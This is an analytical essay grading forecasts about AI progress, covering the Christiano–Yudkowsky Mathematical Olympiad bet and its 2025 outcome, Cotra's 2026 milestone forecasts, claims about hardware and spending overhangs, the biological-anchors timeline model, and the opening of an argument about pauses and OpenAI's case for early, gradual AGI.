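By 2021 Paul Christiano had replaced Hanson as Yudkowsky's main opponent on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The two debated it on Discord that September, with several other researchers joining in. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprised people who thought like Christiano. Christiano found this frustrating and offered to bet on almost anything, but they didn't publish a bet until February 2022. It was about the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

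### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his main reason is that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and it would already have been valuable. He thinks this applies to self-improvement too. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

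Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but saw no reason for them to arrive years ahead or earn much money. He asked which earlier company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and 10% of its market value. He also expected regulators to keep half-good AI products off the market, so a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and end the world before they approved the car. In his view, world output would grow by about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

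The disagreement matters for strategy. In a gradual takeoff, people can test weaker systems and have time to persuade governments, while in a sudden one, any safety method has to be ready before anyone can try it out. But both men would make nearly the same forecast for an ordinary year, because both would extend current trends.

Yudkowsky named some events that would fit Christiano's view better than his own, such as a $10 trillion training run or ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano did not expect those soon either. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could win early only if the world were visibly about to end. They also considered Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant. Christiano expected its value to rise smoothly, but Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated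 for five years or leapt ahead in two.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to betting on their actual disagreement when they discussed the size of future inventions. Christiano said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind matched the best machine translation of the day with a tenth of the computing power. He conceded that the original transformer paper had shown gains of 10 to 100 times on translation, which surprised him, but he expected such large gains to become rarer as the field grew. Yudkowsky expected more of them. They never agreed on terms, and Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the necessary data about expensive models.

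The Olympiad came up when Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI proving theorems. Christiano replied that a gold medal was significantly more than five years away. Someone then noted that Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave about an 8% chance for 2025, and Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. He later said he had doubled a forecast that seemed wrong to him, so the number did not come from a worked-out model of how AI would learn mathematics.

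### The terms

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems, each worth seven points, which contestants attempt over two days in sessions of four and a half hours. A gold medal usually requires five complete solutions, though in some years four are enough. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. He recorded Yudkowsky's figure as over 16% and, after emailing him, treated it as exactly 16%.

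Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with a rule for switching to problem 3 if the subjects made problem 6 a poor choice. Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI solving the hardest problem. Christiano thought a bronze or silver medal was much more likely, at perhaps 20%, but said that such a medal would count for nothing.

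His own estimates rose within days. He began at 1% for 2024 and under 4% for 2025, then went to 8% after looking through old papers and finding that four solutions had earned gold more often than he remembered. He later called the early figures a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are.

Gold was also an easier test than it sounds. One commenter, who had sat on the jury of a similar competition, pointed out that specialised programs could already solve most geometry problems and some kinds of algebra problems. The commenter thought such a system might score 35 points in a year like 2015 without getting close to solving the hardest problem. Christiano agreed that some years might be that lucky, and the bet covered four Olympiads.

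### One bit, or an eighth of one

The scoring uses the likelihood ratio. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2, which is 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If no AI did, Christiano had given that outcome the higher probability, but only just:

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095, which is about 0.13 bits, or an eighth of a bit, to Christiano

The payoffs are uneven because each man thought Christiano would probably win. Using his own 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 bits, after a four-year wait. Using 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits. Christiano would have needed nearly eight wins on these terms to make up for one loss, and he wrote that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

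To see how much one bit of evidence matters, suppose someone gives Yudkowsky and Christiano 1,000 points of trust each and averages their forecasts, weighted by those points, to get a 12% chance of a gold. If it happens, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667. If it doesn't, Yudkowsky ends with 955 and Christiano with 1,045.

Christiano at first recommended roughly this adjustment. A commenter objected that going from equal trust to two to one was far too strong, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if he lost. A factor of 1.05 is 0.07 bits, a fourteenth of the one bit Christiano proposed. Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the bet compared what two people thought after a few hours, whereas the important question was whose model of the world was right. He moved the advice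 about weights into a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much, but he left the one bit in place.

The objection looks even stronger next to other forecasts from the same discussion. One reader gave 30% and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same scoring, that reader beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but nobody would conclude that the reader has a better theory of intelligence. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he wanted Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion. Yudkowsky's one-bit advantage therefore mostly reflects optimism about machine mathematics, which many people shared without expecting a sudden takeoff.

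### The updates Christiano announced in advance

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his own mind. He hedged both figures with a "perhaps" or a "maybe". The last two columns work out how strong he was taking the evidence to be:

| Belief | Before | After a gold | Change in odds | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (AI that remakes the economy) by 2040 | 25% | 40% | × 2.0 | 1.0 |
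| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | × 2.3 | 1.2 |

If these numbers are coherent, they also fix what he should have concluded from four years without a gold. His 30% has to be the average of his two possible later views, weighted by how likely he thought each was:

0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × *x* = 30%, so *x* ≈ 28%

So a win would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff by less than two points. The same figures imply that he gave a gold medal about a 13% chance if the world was heading for a hard takeoff and 6% if it wasn't. Because he thought a gold medal was unlikely either way, he could not have learned much from even a clear result about whether a hard takeoff was coming.

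Christiano also said he would treat a gold as weak evidence on several questions. It would reveal little about the deep nature of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems, or about extending trends, because there was hardly any trend to extend. It would also be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving, and about whether investors put large sums into economically important uses of AI before takeoff.

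That list excludes most of what the two had argued about on Discord, so his plan to shift his probability of hard takeoff by 20 points is a little surprising. He explained that a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts, such as what people choose to work on, limit takeoff more than the steady scaling of models does. He also thought it would show that his error bars were too narrow.

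Dated statements like these protect against the kind of misremembering that Fischhoff found after Nixon's visits. Christiano could not claim in 2025 that he had always thought a gold medal was likely, or that it had never been relevant to takeoff. He had also said that if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less.

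### The 2025 contest

In 2024 AlphaProof, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, solved four of the six problems and reached silver level, which did not settle the bet under Christiano's terms. Before the next contest, he explained how he would judge the bet, in a comment on its prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The system had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best.

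The comment also addressed a disagreement about the deadline. Yudkowsky had once said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% to a version that let companies attempt the 2025 problems until December. Shortly before the contest, traders put the chance of a gold at 45%.

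The deadline did not matter in the end. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei's 19 July announcement that an experimental language model had sat two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and written its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-level result the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Both systems solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and failed on problem 6. According to later comments under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and he confirmed it.

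Problem 6 was in combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest problem under Christiano's rule, and no AI had solved a contest's hardest problem within the four years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had taken part in the Discord conversations, reports in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that multiple AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 contest. Christiano's 4% forecast covered only the period ending in 2025, so these results don't count against it. The outcome by 2025 favored him, but it earned him nothing because Yudkowsky had offered no probability of his own.

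A gold medal also depends on which problems come up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated the five problems the AI systems solved between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. A normal year has two hard problems, but 2025 had only one. In 2024 AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but got only a silver, while the 2025 systems won gold without solving anything rated above 25. Epoch AI credits the 2025 systems with reliability, since each had a single submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

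### From a gold medal to takeoff

The bet settled the specific question it covered, and unlike in the 2008 debate, both sides had stated their probabilities in advance. Based on this result, someone who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky up to twice as much as Christiano, and someone who had trusted Christiano ten times as much could now trust him five times as much. The commenter's objection is a good reason to change that trust much less.

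It is harder to say how beliefs about takeoff should change. AI won gold in one of the four years but failed on the hardest problem, so Christiano's clause for the half-way case applies. His advance statement calls for the probability of a hard takeoff to rise by somewhat less than 20 points, from 30% to nearly 50%. Applying the commenter's factor of 1.05 instead would raise it to 31%. Most of the difference depends on how closely one thinks school mathematics and takeoff are connected, which the contest result cannot settle.

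The gold came early by the standards of 2021, but improvement over the final year was fairly steady, which is a reason to stay near the lower figure. After the silver of 2024, language models did badly on the American national olympiad in March 2025, although Epoch AI's author already thought they had much of what they needed. In May, Google announced that a newer system had solved one of that olympiad's medium-hard problems. The golds followed in July, and models already available to the public did moderately well on the same paper. This looks like gradual progress, but faster than Christiano expected.

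Yudkowsky usually answers arguments of this kind by saying that people can always find a smooth line afterwards, once they know which scores to plot. This objection has some force here, because in 2021 neither man had a graph that pointed to an Olympiad medal. But Christiano's theory allows for surprises about dates, as long as any large jump has useful precursors.

Before the contest, Christiano also commented on pace, writing that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would get gold in an easy year, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, ad hoc combinatorics. Language models then won gold in an easy year, but did not solve a problem of that kind until 2026. The evidence therefore seems better for the first row of his table, on how soon transformative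 AI might arrive, than for the second.

Christiano's 50% was an average over all the ways an AI might win gold, so anyone who adjusts it after seeing how the AI won is choosing with hindsight which details matter. He could have reduced this problem by announcing in advance one update for a specialised theorem prover and another for a general language model. Without that, the most defensible verdict may be Astral Codex Ten's offhand suggestion in 2022 to update a little towards Yudkowsky if an AI won gold, although the blog's author admitted not having followed how the bet connected to the rest of the argument.

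### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Cotra's forecasts show how quickly terms can blur when no outside body enforces them. In January 2026 she chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one at about 20%. She scored them on 13 August with a good deal of help from two AI models:

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
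|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Rival a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet | Make a festival-standard short film | Not met |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent longer game | Not met |
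| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The last item had looked settled to Cotra a few weeks earlier. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and software had checked them. But when she posted that AI had met her forecast, several people replied that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. Human mathematicians who can prove a theorem can usually also write it up, so in January there was little reason to specify which of the two counted. Cotra decided that AI had met the forecast in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. That may well be true, but nobody else can check it, and she was recalling her earlier thinking after she knew what had happened.

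The unclear items affect the total. If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by December, and three by mid-August at a steady pace. Counting the visual novel, three were done by then, which is on schedule. Adding either the party or the paper makes four, about a third ahead of schedule, and adding both makes five, a year's worth in seven months. Cotra's overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and this count supports that only if the party or the paper is counted as done.

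The Olympiad bet held up better because a committee with no stake in it set the problems and the medal boundaries. But clearly defined tasks can be unrepresentative, as Cotra points out about her own list. She picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI systems than the rest of what people do. Whether a proof is correct is among the easiest questions to settle, and a forecaster who bets only on such questions will therefore tend to see AI succeed sooner than it does at other work.

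## Forecasts about spare computing power: hardware overhang, spending overhang and biological anchors

People have argued for years about whether AI was in an "overhang", partly because they used the word for two different forecasts. Forecasts about computing power should otherwise be fairly easy to settle, because analysts can count chips and read company accounts.

The older forecast is about running AI. A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when the software to exploit it arrives, so that use can expand at once. The newer one is about training. A spending overhang is a gap between what developers spend on training and what they could quickly choose to spend. (A later argument about pausing AI development borrowed the word for something else again.)

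A hardware overhang occurs when plenty of idle computing power exists before anyone knows how to build advanced AI with it. Once someone works out how, the AI can run on all of that hardware right away. A spending overhang occurs when developers who have used little computing power discover that more of it produces better AI, and already have the money to buy far more.

### Where the two claims came from

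In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom briefly made the first claim, which Muehlhauser had also made with Anna Salamon in 2012. They supposed that computing power would keep doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence proved very hard to find. By the time someone found them, cheap computers would be everywhere, and copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defined the idea and added the alternative. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will cost a great deal to run and will stay rare.

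Bostrom used the same idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written that year for an online reading group, sets out his equation:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Spare hardware lowers the resistance to improvement, because a team with a working program can make it much more powerful just by buying more machines. Bostrom similarly argued that an AI that had reached human level could quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable.

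One member of the group asked why an AI would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Similarly, if more hardware helps and is cheap, the AI's developers should have been using a lot of it from the start. Another member suggested that an AI might suddenly become able to use these resources, but admitted that the sudden change would then need an explanation. Later events have supported the first member's objection. Developers trained language models on a large part of the internet long before anyone thought the models were close to human level, and they bought as much hardware as they could afford along the way.

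The second claim dates from 2020. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that when OpenAI published GPT-3 that May, most readers scoffed that it was wasteful to train a model more than 100 times larger than the last one for modest gains. Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, drew the opposite conclusion two months later in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020). He put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings, a combined total he rounded to $100 billion. GPT-3's computing therefore cost about 1/20,000 of that total.

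Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". He thought it "entirely plausible right now" that one of them would spend $1 billion or more on a model that size. He also thought existing budgets could support a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times, and that success at that level would attract much more money.

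### A hundred times GPT-3

Jones got the direction right and the date wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the computing power behind the largest language-model training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although data on the leading companies' models are thin after early 2025. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes between

log 100 ÷ log 5 ≈ 2.9 years and log 100 ÷ log 4 ≈ 3.3 years

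This would put the first run of 100 times GPT-3's size in 2023, about 34 to 40 months after the post. That is roughly three years, which is longer than "a timeline in months" normally suggests.

Nine months after Jones's post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project anywhere near 100 times GPT-3. Jones agreed that "reality has substantially undershot my fears", called the post "shrill" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He also made the forecast easier to grade by saying that "measured in months" could mean 18 months at most. A hundredfold increase in 18 months requires growth of about 22 times a year. He then saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within the next 18 months, which requires growth of roughly four to five times a year.

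He explained the mistake by saying he had taken his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety and knew of nobody else who had. His arithmetic on budgets still holds, since the money existed, but the executives who controlled it were much harder to convince than he had expected.

Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to pay for it, according to Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026). OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres across all companies to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. Jones had written that markets in 2020 could not invest on that scale. He meant $1 trillion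 for a single model, so the comparison is loose, but he probably set the limit too low.

How much credit Jones deserves depends on which forecast his is compared with. Anyone who had extended the growth trend since 2012, about fourfold a year, would have predicted the date more accurately. But most of the recent growth had come from rising budgets, and such a trend has to stop when the budgets run out. Jones showed that this point was still a long way off, which no one could have known from the trend alone.

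He also listed things that might stop the growth. The list is useful because he said in advance which ones worried him:

| Possible obstacle | Jones's view in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | A published analysis implied a breakdown at about three times GPT-3's computing power, but he suspected he had misread it | The largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year |
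| Chip supply | Several projects of 100 times GPT-3's size could use up the supply, and factories could not expand within months | Chips ran short in 2026 |
| Cost of running the models | Around $2 a page at 1,000 times the scale, too cheap to matter | Heavy use of AI agents became the main cause of the shortage |
| Rivals competing away the profits | Unlikely to matter while so much human work was left to replace | Revenue at the AI company Anthropic went from a yearly rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 |

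He was mostly right, although the third row should be read carefully. He asked whether running costs would deter companies, and they did not. The models were cheap and useful enough that people ran them constantly, and this use took up the chips.

### Many copies at once

The reasoning behind the first claim failed, but much of its conclusion came true anyway. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined software lagging behind hardware. Yudkowsky's guess in 2008 that an old desktop could run a mind was an extreme version of the same idea. Instead, developers improved their software largely by using more hardware, so each leading system has needed close to the most powerful machines available. On its own, that suggests powerful AI would be expensive and rare, which is the alternative AI Impacts described.

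What rescued the conclusion is that a neural network costs far more to train than to run. Gwern called this the "neural net overhang" in a comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, and put the ratio in the millions. The figures in Jones's post show how it works. His $5 million pays for about 500 graphics chips for a year. He estimated that GPT-3 could write 500 pages for a dollar, including the cost of the hardware. The machines that trained it could therefore write

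5,000,000 × 500 = 2.5 billion pages a year, or about 6.8 million a day

At ten pages a day each, that is the output of 680,000 people. GPT-3 could not do those people's jobs, but if a network trained in the same way could, the hardware to do the work of hundreds of thousands of people would be available on the day training finished. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) made this version of the claim explicit, estimating that millions of copies of an AI with general human ability could be run.

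The ratio depends on how much working a model does before it answers, and since about 2024 the leading models have done a lot. If a page of finished work takes 100 pages of working, the number of writers falls from 680,000 to 6,800. Developers also want the same machines for training the next model, so they rarely have the whole cluster free.

Large numbers of copies do run at once. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a long task on its own, and one request can keep it running for hours. Second Thoughts reports that software engineers often run many agents at a time, and can use more computing in a day than a casual ChatGPT user might in a year.

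Muehlhauser and Bostrom went further and expected the copies to outnumber people. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power in operation for AI at the end of 2025 equalled about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips. For the copies to match a world population of 8 billion, each chip would have to run 500 of them and do nothing else. If capacity keeps doubling every seven months, as Second Thoughts reports it has been, 14 copies per chip would be enough by the end of 2028. Outnumbering people was therefore still out of reach at the end of 2025, but growth in capacity alone might change that before the decade ends.

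It is harder to say whether the claim has resolved, because it concerns what happens once "human-level" software arrives. If the first good chatbots, in late 2022 and early 2023, already qualified, then the forecast failed, because little hardware was waiting for them and the copies multiplied over several years while the factories caught up. By Second Thoughts' count, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, so companies have built nearly all of today's stock since then.

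If the agents of 2026 are the first to qualify, millions of chips were already available to run them, and the forecast looks much more successful. If no system has qualified yet, the forecast is still open. People could reach these different verdicts while agreeing on how many chips existed in each month. Critics and supporters can also switch to whichever definition suits them, because the claim has no resolution criteria from 2014.

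### From overhang to crunch

Most of what existed in advance was the means to make and use the hardware. Second Thoughts lists what was in place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. Vast amounts of text were digital, and most office work had moved onto computers, where an AI could do it. Newman compares the situation to the early World Wide Web, which spread fast because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

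By the second quarter of 2026 he thought this slack was running out. Demand for agents was growing faster than supply, and AI companies had tightened their usage limits or begun to charge by use. The rent for H100 chips had been falling as they aged, but it began to rise sharply, even for four-year-old chips. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in 2026. In April, Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that several leading labs feared they had spent too little on computing, and that OpenAI had shut down its video generator Sora to free up capacity. He wrote that companies willing to spend irresponsible amounts could not get the supplies.

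This nearly resolves the question of the spending overhang. In 2020 chips were available but companies were not willing to spend heavily on them, since GPT-3 had used the equivalent of only 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter. In 2026 companies are willing to pay but chips are scarce, so a company that decided to spend ten times as much would mostly bid up the price of chips that others were already using.

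OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's example, the two start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, quadrupling every year would require the industry's investment to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

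The shortage weakens the hardware claim but doesn't refute it, because chips can be both numerous and scarce. They are scarce in 2026 because so many copies of useful AI systems are running. But the shortage leaves no idle stock for a new system to take over, which makes a sudden jump much less likely. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it finished a far better system and somehow obtained every other AI chip on Earth, it could run only seven to ten times as much as before.

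Even that would take time and money, as a smaller case suggests. Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre called Colossus 1, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and in 2026 agreed to rent it to Anthropic, whose models were in greater demand. This fits AI Impacts' definition, in which hardware is diverted to more capable software. But Anthropic may have to pay as much as $15 billion a year for this site and part of a second one.

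A software breakthrough could also end the shortage and revive the original claim. If someone discovered a method that gave the same ability with a hundredth of the computing power, the chips that now run short would immediately become a surplus, and there are vastly more of them than in 2014. The hardware overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described needs such a breakthrough, and the shortage is no evidence about whether one is coming.

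### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a long report that used the same trends to estimate when someone could train an AI capable of transforming the economy. She estimated how much computation the training would take, and how soon anyone would have that much. The first estimate relied on comparisons with biology, which she called "biological anchors". One was the computation in a human brain, with different allowances for how far ahead the AI had to plan. Another was the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then took a weighted average of the anchors.

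The rest is division on a logarithmic scale. If the largest training run today uses C, the AI will need R, and the effective amount grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

T = log(R/C) ÷ log *g*

"Effective" here means adjusted for better algorithms. A method that needs half the computation for the same result counts as a doubling of effective computing power. So *g* is the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in efficiency.

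The median forecast was 2053. By 2026, nearly everyone in the field thought this was too late, including Cotra, who had moved her own estimate to about 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines which part of the forecast failed, relying on a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with figures from Epoch AI.

Cotra was close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. That was a considerable success for 2020, since it amounted to forecasting the data-centre boom. She left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a small error. Her big error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Overall, she expected effective computing power to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7.

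Because the inputs are explicit, anyone can correct them one at a time. The distance to cover was about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. With constant growth from 2020, the formula gives:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast in 2020 | 3.6 times | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7 times | 17.9 years | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 years | 2033 |
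| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 years | 2032 |

These dates come from a simpler calculation than Cotra's. She averaged over many requirements and expected spending growth to slow later on, which gave her a median of 2053. But the simpler calculation shows that the growth rate mattered more than the requirement. Getting one growth rate wrong moved the date by more than eight years, whereas a tenfold error in the requirement, at her growth rate, moves it by less than two. Most critics at the time focused on the requirement, because an estimate that included the brain activity of prehistoric worms was easy to mock. Astral Codex Ten finds that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, would hardly have changed the result.

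Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the figure because she thought researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability nobody has yet built. Later research showed that the rate can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. In the simple calculation, her downward adjustment accounts for nearly four years of the delay and her choice of evidence for about five.

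Judged by what she knew at the time, Cotra did fairly well on candour and less well on where she put her effort. She wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component, and the blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that line as a reason for distrust. In hindsight algorithms seem the obvious weak point, but Nostalgebraist mentioned them almost in passing and mainly attacked her reliance on Moore's law, which turned out not to matter much. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research came closer. He expected faster algorithmic progress, with two more years of data than Cotra had, and objected that she had used single fixed values for the growth rates instead of ranges. Ranges would have shown how much the forecast depended on those rates. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones most forecasters now expect.

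Crox's corrected model gives 2030, and Astral Codex Ten overstates the case by treating this as a vindication of the method once two inputs are fixed. Crox corrected a 2023 revision by Tom Davidson, who had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding the effect of AI speeding up AI research. So 10 of the 23 years came from a change to the model and 13 from better inputs. Although the true values of the inputs are now known, the 2030 date is still a forecast. The post notes that the date matches current opinion, but people in 2026 formed their opinions partly from the same growth figures.

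Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He expected a new approach to AI that nobody could forecast from growth rates, and he argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would find something else first. No such approach has appeared, but his conclusion that the 2050s was too late an estimate now looks right. He is harder to grade than Cotra because he offered no rates, so if the 2050s come to look too early after all, nobody will be able to tell which step in his argument failed.

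The main advantage of explicit parameters is that they make a forecast easier to grade. Muehlhauser and Bostrom described a mechanism without numbers, so deciding whether they were right first requires defining terms at length. Jones gave detailed numbers for 2020 but only a single vague one for the future, so his grade depends on how that one is read. Cotra gave a growth rate for each part of her forecast, and readers could check those rates after five years without waiting for 2053. However, the "actual" rate of algorithmic progress is itself an estimate, and a judge who picks the task afterward has some control over how inaccurate Cotra's forecast looks. Her date also did not hold up, even though she was right about most of the parts.

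### When the forecast may have caused the spending

Companies spent the money, and some of the people who predicted this were also, in effect, telling them that it would pay off. A moderator who promoted *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong worried that it might encourage AI companies to scale up without regard for safety, but decided after some discussion that it added little risk. When a reader wanted to share Gwern's comment on why OpenAI's rivals were falling behind, someone objected that the comment was in effect an essay urging those rivals to compete.

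A forecast can be graded true or false without knowing whether it influenced events. Jones's 18 months passed without a hundredfold project, and OpenAI's budget is the same size whoever inspired it. But if a forecast may have helped cause the outcome it predicted, its success reveals less about the forecaster's understanding. Suppose a spending boom had an 80% chance if Jones's picture of the industry was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. A boom then favours his picture by 4 to 1. Now suppose his argument had a 10% chance of setting off a boom wherever none would have come by itself. The probabilities become 82% and 28%, and the ratio drops to 2.9. If his argument had a 50% chance of doing so, they become 90% and 60%, and the ratio drops to 1.5.

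Jones's forecast should be discounted very little for the possibility that his post itself influenced spending. If it had moved budgets, the effect should have appeared soon after publication, and he said that the people with the money were not persuaded. He also noted in the comments that executives hardly needed an essay to make them ask why a competitor had something they lacked, because OpenAI had shown them GPT-3. Someone replied that asking the question does not change a large company's direction, and gave the example of carmakers who had known for years that electric cars were coming. Spending took off after ChatGPT had attracted hundreds of millions of users and billions in revenue, which explains the increase far better than any forum post does.

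Believers in scaling who had a budget deserve much less credit than those without one for predicting that others would eventually pour money into large models, because they were partly predicting the effects of their own work. Gwern wrote in a 2020 comment that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money to scale up but did not believe in scaling, while people at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, did believe in it and bet the company on it. By 2022 he thought both Google labs had moved a long way towards OpenAI's view.

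The people who bet on scaling also predicted that models would keep improving as training runs grew. They could persuade a company to buy a hundred times as many chips, but their arguments could not make the resulting model any better. In 2020 many experts expected the extra money to buy very little. The models did keep improving, and the people who bet on scaling deserve full credit for predicting it, whether or not it was wise to act on the prediction.

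## The claim that a pause would cause a later jump

By 2023 people were also using "overhang" in arguments about whether to halt AI development. A pause overhang is the catch-up jump in AI ability that critics of a halt expect when the halt ends. Spare computing power builds up because a law or an agreement stops developers from using it, whereas in a hardware overhang the software to use it is missing.

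The argument matters because many of the people who make it take the dangers of AI seriously. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI for five years and then lift the ban. Chip designers keep working in the meantime, so the same money buys more computing power by the time the ban ends. Developers then all rush to train much larger systems than any before. Abilities that would have arrived over five years arrive within months. Safety researchers get no intermediate systems to practise on, and everyone else has less time to adjust.

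Each step could fail. Chips might improve more slowly if some of their biggest customers stopped buying. The ban might never end, or might end gradually. Developers who were out of practice might use the bigger machines badly. Even if a jump did come, it would be worse than steady progress only if the lost experience mattered more than the time gained from the ban.

### OpenAI's case for arriving early

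OpenAI used a version of this argument to defend its own speed. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman wrote in February 2023, argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, is safer than a sudden one. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered soon and slow the safest combination, partly because an early arrival would probably mean "less of a compute overhang". If building the first AGI took nearly all the computing power anyone could assemble, nobody could quickly build one a hundred times larger.

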